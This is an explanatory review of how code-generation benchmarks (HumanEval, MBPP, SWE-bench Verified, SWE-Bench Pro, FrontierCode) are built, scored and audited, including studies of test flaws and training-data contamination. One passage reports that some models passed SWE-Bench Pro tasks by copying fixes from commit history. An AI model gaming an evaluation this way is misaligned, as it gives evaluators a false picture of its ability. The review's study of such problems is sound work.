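Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because they had trained Codex on Python code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which could already contain solutions to existing problems. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from Codeforces, one of the sources of APPS.

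If a benchmark's problems are newly written, a model's training data can't contain published solutions to those exact problems until the benchmark is public, but it may contain nearly the same code from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that writing problems by hand didn't guarantee they were new, and some of their problems are so simple that many programmers must have solved them before.

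*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 problems written by people with basic knowledge of Python, each with a solution and three tests. The prompt includes all three tests used to mark the model's program. Austin and colleagues found that programs that passed these tests usually passed additional ones too. Their largest model solved 59.6% of the test problems, where a problem counted as solved if any of 80 programs passed.

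Some of the problems were vague. One asked for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying whether squares of different sizes counted. The team edited a subset of the problems to make the descriptions clear and the tests consistent with them. On 100 problems that appeared in both versions, the model's score rose from 63% to 79% after editing, so the original wording had understated its ability.

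### One HumanEval problem, from prompt to verdict

One of the easiest HumanEval problems is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The procedure has five steps.

1. The prompt contains the function's first line, `def incr_list(l: list):`, and a docstring that describes the task. The docstring includes two examples, one of which turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4.
2. The model continues the text, for instance with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.
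3. The script stops the model when it starts something new, such as a second function. Otherwise, Codex would keep writing.
4. The script joins the prompt and the model's code into one program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which harmful code can do little damage.
5. The script calls the function with the inputs in the problem's tests and compares the results with the expected ones. The program passes only if every result is right.

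Fried gives an example of a wrong answer, `[i - 1 for i in l]`, which returns 0, 1, 2 for the list 1, 2, 3 and fails. A longer answer that builds the new list in a loop passes.

Codex solved this problem in about 90% of its attempts. For two other problems that Chen and colleagues show, the rates were 17% and 0.5%.

### Calculating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes. But the result can change a lot from run to run, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number, n, counted the c programs that passed, and calculated for each problem

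pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass.

pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30

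pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

A simpler formula would use the observed pass rate, c/n, to calculate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For k = 5 this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. It amounts to putting each program back before picking the next, so the same failed program can be picked more than once.

On average, the simpler formula gives too low a score. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of writing a working program, so its true pass@5 is about 0.83. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with ten programs each, the number that passed would vary. Chen and colleagues' formula would average 0.83 across these experiments, and the simpler one only 0.76. The simpler formula gives the true value in the example above only because exactly three of the ten programs passed. Its error shrinks as n grows, so a team that used it could raise its score just by generating more programs.

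Someone still has to tell which of the k programs works, as with candidate patches in bug repair. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. With 100 programs, at least one passed for 77.5% of the problems. But when Chen and colleagues picked the program the model gave the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, the score was 44.5%, which is closer to what a programmer without tests would get.

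### HumanEval scores then and now

In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems when it generated one program per problem, while GPT-J solved 11.4% and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 programs per problem, Codex solved 70.2% according to the Codex paper's abstract and 72.3% according to its results table.

Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval is now useful mainly as a record of how weak these models were in 2021. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 88.4%, leaving only 19 problems unsolved. Models have improved a great deal since then, so HumanEval is no longer much use for comparing the best ones.

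### EvalPlus: 80 times as many tests

HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that many wrong programs pass these tests. In one problem, the function must return the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements but then converted the list to a set, which does not preserve order. The results happened to come out in the right order on all of HumanEval's tests.

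Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a system that generates additional tests.

1. It gives ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing test inputs, and asks for more difficult inputs. This produces about 30 per problem.
2. It makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
3. It discards invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function needs a positive one. For 83 of the problems, the team wrote these conditions by hand.
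4. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on every remaining input and compares the results.

The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem. Because the method depends on correct reference solutions, Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 and found faults in 18 of the originals. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. A date-checking function rejected December 31 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of HumanEval's own tests had exposed this.

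The table shows the percentage of problems solved by six of the 26 models when each wrote its single most likely program.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| CodeLlama, 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| StarCoder | 34.1 | 29.3 |

GPT-4 failed 20 of the 145 problems it had appeared to solve. Almost every score fell, which is strong evidence that the original tests were too weak.

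The evidence that better tests change the ranking is less convincing. Liu and colleagues emphasised that WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT on the better tests. WizardCoder's lead is two problems, and it disappears when the programs are random samples instead of the most likely ones (54.5% against ChatGPT's 62.5%). Phind's lead is six problems, but with random samples Phind was already ahead on the original HumanEval, 71.6% to 69.4%. In two other reversals in the paper, both between much weaker models, the final difference is one problem.

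Most of the 764 tests were also unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected a smaller set, averaging 16 tests per problem, mainly by keeping those that had exposed wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this set, close to its 76.2% on the full one. When they selected about 11 tests per problem only to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, because those tests missed more of its wrong programs.

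### Why a pass rate is an upper bound

A correct program passes every valid test, but a program that passes every test may still be wrong, as with plausible patches in bug repair. If the tests and descriptions are sound, the share of programs that pass is therefore an upper bound on the share that are correct. Adding valid tests can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged. Even HumanEval+ gives only an upper bound, since no finite set of tests covers every possible input.

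This reasoning does not hold if a test is wrong or the description is ambiguous, because a correct program can then fail. These flaws can affect scores as much as weak tests do. Editing MBPP problems raised the score by 16 points, while the extra tests in HumanEval+ lowered GPT-4's by 12. An old pass rate can therefore be too high or too low, and adding tests corrects only the rates that are too high.

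### Real libraries and harder tasks

Most HumanEval and MBPP problems need only what is built into Python, but working programmers rely heavily on libraries, collections of code that others have written. DS-1000, from 2022, tests library use with 1,000 data science problems based on Stack Overflow questions. Its tests vary with the kind of output. If the task is to draw a chart, for example, a script extracts the chart's elements and checks them. Because models had probably trained on Stack Overflow, the researchers altered some problems, such as by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest.

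ODEX covers 79 Python libraries and has questions in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. Fried explains that the wider choice of libraries makes testing harder. A correct program that picks a random whole number from 3 to 5 can return 3, 4 or 5, and one that sends data to a website may work today and fail next month. BigCodeBench, from 2024, also tests the use of libraries, with tasks that combine functions from several of them.

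Another extension, MultiPL-E, translated the tests of HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other programming languages. Translating a test is fairly easy when its values are simple, such as numbers and lists. Models generally did better in languages that have more code on GitHub.

Newer benchmarks have kept the basic design. *CodeEval* (2026) gives each problem a description, a reference solution and tests, but also labels it by topic and difficulty (beginner, intermediate or advanced). Researchers can then see which topics and difficulty levels a model fails on, as well as how often it fails.

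### Faults in the questions

In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) checked the prompts in benchmarks rather than the tests. They read 3,566 prompts from nine code generation benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and ODEX, and found at least one problem in 82% of them.

Most of these problems were minor. More than two-thirds of the prompts had formatting issues, such as a comment in a non-standard style. Another 1,321 had a function name that didn't describe the task, but about 95% of those came from two datasets that routinely give their functions names like `problem`. More than half of the prompts came from MXEval, a collection of adapted versions of HumanEval, MBPP and a set of mathematics problems.

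The faults most likely to make a correct program fail were much rarer. The team judged 124 descriptions unclear (3.5%) and found 15 prompts with a wrong example (0.4%). Two of the 15 were among the 132 HumanEval prompts the team read.

Siddiq and colleagues also corrected the HumanEval prompts and tested five models on both versions. The results were mixed, and they are hard to trust because StarCoder passed only 3.5% of the original Python problems with one program per problem, about a tenth of its score in Liu and colleagues' tests. Something other than the wording probably made the programs fail. Austin and colleagues' comparison on MBPP is better evidence that unclear questions lower scores.

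Siddiq and colleagues examined 371 real conversations in which developers had asked ChatGPT for Python or Java code, and about half contained similar problems in the prompts. Spelling mistakes may therefore make a benchmark more like everyday use, but a wrong example only makes its scores less accurate.

### What tests don't measure

Tests check what a program does on certain inputs. If someone renamed the variables in `max` to meaningless letters, the method would still pass, but a colleague would find it harder to read and change. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* describes readability and maintainability as matters for human reviewers.

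Ordinary tests can also miss security flaws. Suppose a function looks up a customer by taking the name a user types and inserting it directly into a database command. It works for every normal name, but an attacker can type a name that contains a command. Chen and colleagues warned in 2021 that Codex could suggest insecure code, which pass@k would not reveal. Siddiq and colleagues mention SALLM, a separate benchmark that measures how often generated code is vulnerable.

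Tests partly measure speed, because a program fails if it exceeds the time limit. On the introductory APPS problems, Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs per problem and kept those that passed the examples in the question. A program chosen from these passed the full tests 22.8% of the time, or 25.1% if they ignored the time limit. But a program that finishes just within the limit counts the same as one 100 times faster. The survey covers two benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, that measure efficiency directly.

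A pass rate also gives no credit for a program that is almost right. Fried describes a 2022 study by Dibia and colleagues in which professional programmers rated HumanEval answers by how useful they would be as a starting point. Pass@1 matched these ratings better than BLEU or edit similarity did, but a combination of pass@1 and edit similarity matched them best.

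## Do tests taken from real repositories measure software engineering ability?

Tests taken from real repositories measure software engineering ability only in part. Fixing a real bug in a large project is much closer to a programmer's work than solving a HumanEval problem. But programmers usually write a repository's tests to check one particular fix, and such tests can reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these benchmarks, these errors are now larger than the gaps between the leading systems' scores, though far smaller than the improvement in scores since 2024.

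### From an issue to a task

On GitHub, an issue is a bug report or feature request. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept, or merge. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned issues and their merged fixes into tasks.

1. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
2. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file.
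3. They separated each pull request into its tests and its other changes. The other changes are the gold patch, the human-written solution.
4. They ran the tests on the old code, first without the gold patch and then with it. They kept the task only if the software installed and ran properly, and at least one test failed the first time and passed the second.

This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests. For each one, the model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch has to pass the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, which check whether it resolves the issue. It also has to pass tests that passed before the fix, which check that it hasn't broken anything else.

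Unlike a repair tool on Defects4J, the model can't run these tests while it looks for a fix, so the issue has to describe everything the tests will check. The people who wrote the issues had no reason to be that thorough.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code. The gold patch changes about 33 lines on average. Two projects, the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy, supply more than half of the tasks.

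In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. These scores are now out of date, and they depended partly on a keyword search, which chose files for each model because none could read a whole project. In almost half of the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens found none of the files that needed changing. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it resolved 4.8%.

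Researchers soon built better scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it search the code, edit files and run commands. OpenAI noted in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that GPT-4's score on an easier 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

### SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. In one task, the issue described a function in the machine learning library scikit-learn that ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to give a warning with specific wording. The project's programmers had chosen that wording later, while discussing the pull request, so a model that saw only the issue had almost no chance of passing.

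OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. They recruited 93 software developers and had three of them review each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either scale from any one developer excluded the task.

Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems and chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so for SWE-bench Verified.

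GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set contained easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had probably understated what models could do.

Developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. The benchmark therefore mostly tests short repairs to well-known Python libraries. It provides little evidence about whether a model can design a system or work out what a customer needs.

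### A function name that the task never mentions

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

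- In 49 tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution.
- In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other seven had various other problems.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, belongs to the first group. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. For this line of code, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`:

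```python
def __init__(self, a: str = None):
```

The programmer who fixed the problem wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of the test files imports it by name:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose a model writes an equally good function but calls it `read_type_hint`. The diagrams come out right, but the test file imports `get_annotation`, so Python stops with an import error before running any test in that file. The model fails the task because it did not guess a name that appears nowhere in the issue.

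Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this problem and tried to exclude tasks whose tests used newly created functions. They looked for import errors when the tests ran without the gold patch. This check missed the Pylint task, and the three developers who reviewed the task for SWE-bench Verified didn't exclude it either.

A task from SymPy shows the second kind of flaw. The original pull request fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

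OpenAI found flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and these are especially likely to include tasks with unfair tests. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

### Gold patches from memory

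OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were supposed to be almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and the correct version was 4.1.

To look for more signs of contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the gold patch, the tests and 15 turns to draw out details of the task that a model should not have had. A separate model rated how much each answer revealed. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems and solutions.

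The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identification number of a Django task. It reproduced the gold patch, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain without memorisation.
- GPT-5.2 received part of a description and produced the two lines that the gold patch adds to a login function. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the code that looks for a missing username elsewhere. Its version would reject some logins that the real one accepts.
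- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted code that a fix in the astronomy library Astropy had deleted, along with the comment above it. That code had been in the library before the fix, so the model could have learned it from an older copy.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so the audit can't show how many points of a score come from memory. It does show that contamination and unfair tests are worse together, because a model that remembers `get_annotation` passes the Pylint task, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix probably fails it.

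OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark with 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, including business applications. Some of its tasks could take a professional hours or days. People added requirements and details of the expected interface to the descriptions, which should have prevented cases like the Pylint one. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

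In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by reading the project's code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, 34.1% of the public set.

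Some tests were still too strict, and some descriptions still left out requirements or misled models. In one case reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asked for a single space, but the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too weak, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers identified weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

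Models can pass broken tasks. A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Weak tests probably account for some of these passes. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models had passed tasks by copying the fix from the project's commit history.

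OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it. Others have since produced their own counts of faulty tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used language models to find tests that were too strict. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged problems.

| Who checked the 731 public tasks | Faulty tasks | Share | What they counted |
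|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% | broken tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34.1% | broken tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 | 35% | tests too strict |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 480 | 66% | tasks repaired or removed |

Both of OpenAI's reviews covered only the 286 tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could have found more than 39% of all tasks to be broken. The V2 team probably also repaired faults that OpenAI would have considered too minor to make a task broken. The team's cleaned version has 642 tasks.

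### How large are the errors, and do they change the ranking?

Aggarwal and Hu also estimated how common overly strict tests are across SWE-bench Verified. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, without the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both answers were no.

Among tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Each sound task had been solved by at least 90% of the top systems, so the method may wrongly flag harder tasks more often.

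It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. In one of these tasks, Django crashes when someone submits an extremely large year in a date form. The only change requested in the issue is that Django stop crashing, but the test requires the result to be exactly "0-0-0". Django already returns other invalid dates as the user entered them, and a fix that did the same here would fail the test.

On average, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed. This time, 61% passed.

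Loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some of the 61% are probably wrong too. If all of the 61% were right, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

Weak tests, by contrast, raise scores because they let wrong patches pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five passing patches was wrong. Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, report that strengthened tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent with a score of 79% would lose about 14 points.

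The two errors are similar in size and partly cancel out, so an overall score of 79% could be nearly right even if the verdicts on many individual tasks are wrong. This assumes the added tests are fair, but they could also be too strict.

Aggarwal and Hu argue that weak tests distort the ranking, noting that all of the top 30 systems changed rank under the stricter tests of *SWE-ABS*. But Dong and colleagues found that strengthened tests reversed the order of about as many pairs of agents as discarding the same share of passing patches at random did, so weak tests don't seem to favour particular agents. The order changes easily because the agents' scores are so close, with 3.6 points between first and tenth place. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the two leaders have each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and chance alone could decide the order of scores this close.

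Overly strict tests could affect systems less evenly. Aggarwal and Hu's estimated gains differ between systems by up to 27 tasks, or 5.4 points, which is more than the spread of the top ten. However, weaker systems have more failed patches to recover, so part of that difference may only bring them closer to the leaders.

None of these errors is large enough to explain the rise from GPT-4o's 33.2% in 2024 to the leaders' 79.2% on the same 500 tasks. Contamination may have contributed, but much of that improvement must be real.

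Replacing a benchmark can change a ranking more than repairing its tests. Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch, along with their tests. As a result, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Copied solutions could explain why rivals scored higher than Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, but not why Codex did so much worse there than on the other tests.

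Evidence from DeepSWE suggests that many grading errors come from reusing a project's tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that an independent judge disputed the grade in 1.4% of runs on DeepSWE and 32.4% on SWE-Bench Pro.

### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

A patch can pass every fair test and still be too messy for a maintainer to accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite experiments by the research group METR in which models with high scores on existing benchmarks often produced such patches. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change. Its creators work at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. (This is a different Lu from the one behind CodeXGLUE.)

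The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. The projects' own maintainers wrote them and spent more than 40 hours on each, which adds up to over 6,000 hours. They also wrote the grading criteria, which combine several kinds of check:

- Tests check what the code does. If a correct patch uses different names from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to it, which would have rescued `read_type_hint`.
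- The tests that the agent writes must fail on the original code. Otherwise they don't detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and lines changed catch patches that alter unrelated code.
- A language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, so a patch that misses only non-blocking criteria worth 20% of the total weight scores 80%.

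One task asks for a new C++ function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and says to use it for every warning in the program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The second line bypasses the new function and writes directly to standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes there too, so the whole warning appears in the right place and an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second line's part of the warning would still go to standard error. The maintainer made this a blocker, and the patch scored 0.

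A careful programmer could work out how to handle multi-line warnings from the instruction to use the function for every warning, but nobody could work out the name `get_annotation`. A critic could still call the handling of multi-line warnings another unstated requirement, since the task description doesn't spell it out. The maintainer has to judge less clear cases. Whoever writes a task also writes a valid alternative solution and checks that it passes, to guard against criteria that are too strict.

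In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0*. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average. It also emphasizes thoroughness more. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug occurs in a related part, the agent should fix both.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle, and an AI agent found a security hole in one project's version. SWE-bench takes its gold patches and tests from merged changes like these.

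The table shows the scores that Cognition published for eight models, each at its best setting.

| Model | Version 2.0 (%) | Version 1.1 (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
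| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The figures in the table are average scores. The share of patches that a maintainer would merge must be at least as high, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for lesser faults.

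Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as they did SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The main evidence for FrontierCode's accuracy is Cognition's own analysis, which it described in two ways when it announced the first version. In one place, it reported a rate of false positives (wrong patches that pass) 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. In another, it applied the 81% to all grading errors, compared with "other leading benchmarks".

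## How much of a score comes from code the model has already seen?

In the cases researchers have measured, the share ranges from almost nothing to about half. Removing copied files from one code completion test halved a model's accuracy at predicting names. On SWE-bench Verified, excluding the fixes that one leading system could have seen lowers its score by four points, but most of that drop has another cause. Many of the models in these studies are out of date, but researchers still look for contamination in much the same ways.

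### Copied files on GitHub

Programmers often copy whole files from one project to another. Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, analysed more than 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript from 4.5 million GitHub projects. Only about 85 million of the files were distinct, even though they left out forks. If a researcher divides such a collection at random, many test files will have a copy in the training set.

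Exact copies are easy to find and remove. Near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same library file, are harder. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, looked for them in ten datasets, including the GitHub Java Corpus that he had helped to create. His detector lists the names and literal values in each file and compares the lists by Jaccard similarity:

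J(A, B) = (items in both A and B) / (items in A or B or both)

Suppose a file contains 20 different names and values, and someone copies it and renames one variable. The two files share 19 of 21 distinct items, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 19/21, or 0.90. Allamanis counted two files as near-duplicates if J was above 0.8 and a second version of J, which also counts how often each item occurs, was above 0.7. The detector skips files with fewer than 20 names, because short files can look alike by chance. He read 200 of the pairs it found and judged them all real duplicates, but this doesn't show how many it missed.

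For seven of the datasets, the table gives the share of files that are surplus copies, meaning every copy of a file after the first. The last column shows how many test files would have a near-duplicate in the training set after a random 60:40 split.

| Dataset | Surplus copies | Test files with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| CONCODE | 68.7% | 77.8% |
| GitHub Java Corpus | 24.8% | 29.6% |
| JavaScript-150k | 20.7% | 24.1% |
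| Java-Large | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python docstring corpus | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| Python-150k | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Java-Small | 4.7% | 5.7% |

The datasets' creators had already tried to remove exact copies. Small, curated collections generally had fewer near-duplicates. The rate of surplus copies in Java-Large (1.9 million files) is more than four times the rate in Java-Small (about 80,000 files).

CONCODE's 77.8% figure needs some caution because its examples are single methods, which resemble each other more than whole files do, and its standardised variable names may have made unrelated methods look alike. The official split also separates methods by repository, so the real overlap between training and test methods should be lower.

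### What the copies add to a score

Allamanis divided a measured score into two parts:

measured score = (1 − d) × f + d × b

If a share d of the test files are surplus copies, the measured score is (1 − d)f + db, where f is the average score when each file counts once and b is the average score on the surplus copies. For example, if d is 20%, and a model predicts 50% of the tokens correctly in the distinct files and 75% in the copies, the measured score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55%. The same arithmetic works if d is the share of test files that have a copy in the training set. This kind of duplication is more serious because the model can memorise those files.

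To measure how duplicated code affects scores, Allamanis trained models on data that still contained duplicates. He then scored each model on two versions of the test set, one with copies of training files and one without.

| Task | Measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, all tokens | accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Completion, identifiers | accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
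| Guessing variable names | accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Naming a method | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Writing docstrings | BLEU | 13.86 | 12.32 |

The completion results are averages over five random splits of JavaScript-150k. They varied by less than a point between splits, so chance can't explain the differences. About 24% of the test files had copies in the training set. Using that share in the formula, we estimate that the model correctly predicted roughly 74% of all tokens and 46% of identifiers in the copied files. This is only an estimate because the copied files may have been longer or shorter than the rest.

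Performance dropped most on identifiers, because they are the hardest tokens to predict in unfamiliar code. Identifiers also accounted for most of the later gains in Allamanis and Sutton's 2013 learning curves, and some of those gains may have come from copied files, even with the data split by project.

When Allamanis increased the size of a completion model's internal representations, the gap between its scores with and without duplicates widened, which he attributed to the extra capacity for memorising files. A larger model can therefore beat a smaller one on a test set with duplicates without being any better on new code. He recommended including a simple baseline that copies the nearest training example, like the one that beat a neural model at writing commit messages. If the baseline does surprisingly well, the dataset probably contains duplicates.

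Removing the duplicates from the training data as well barely changed the completion model's accuracy on new code, which went from 49.1% to 49.2%. The model that named methods improved from 44.7% to 46.0%, while the one that guessed variable names fell from 34.4% to 29.4%. For most of the models, then, training on duplicates did not improve performance on new code.

Whether a test should exclude code the model has already seen depends on how the tool will be used. Programmers paste copied code instead of typing it, so a completion tool rarely has to predict it, and a test of that tool should leave it out. But a tool that restores readable names in scrambled JavaScript will often be used on the same popular libraries, so a fair test of it would include them.

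### Splitting by project and by time

Splitting the data by project removes many of the duplicates. In Java-Large, it lowered the share of test files with a copy in the training set from 24.1% to 8.9%. Some duplicates remained because developers also copy code between projects, so Allamanis advised researchers to remove near-duplicates as well.

Many researchers continued to use datasets that contained duplicate examples. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation*, tested eight language models on five datasets, including CONCODE and Bugs2Fix. They found that some of the datasets had examples that appeared in both the training and test sets, which raised the scores, and that some test sets repeated examples.

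A split by time doesn't remove every copy either, because someone can paste an old function into a new file.

Time also matters when the model reads the rest of a repository while it works. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, pointed out that benchmarks usually supply the latest version of the project, which may include code written after the function the model has to write. In one of their examples, the target is `register_lookup`, from 2019, and the latest version contains a very similar function from 2022, `register_instance_lookup`, which the original programmer couldn't have consulted.

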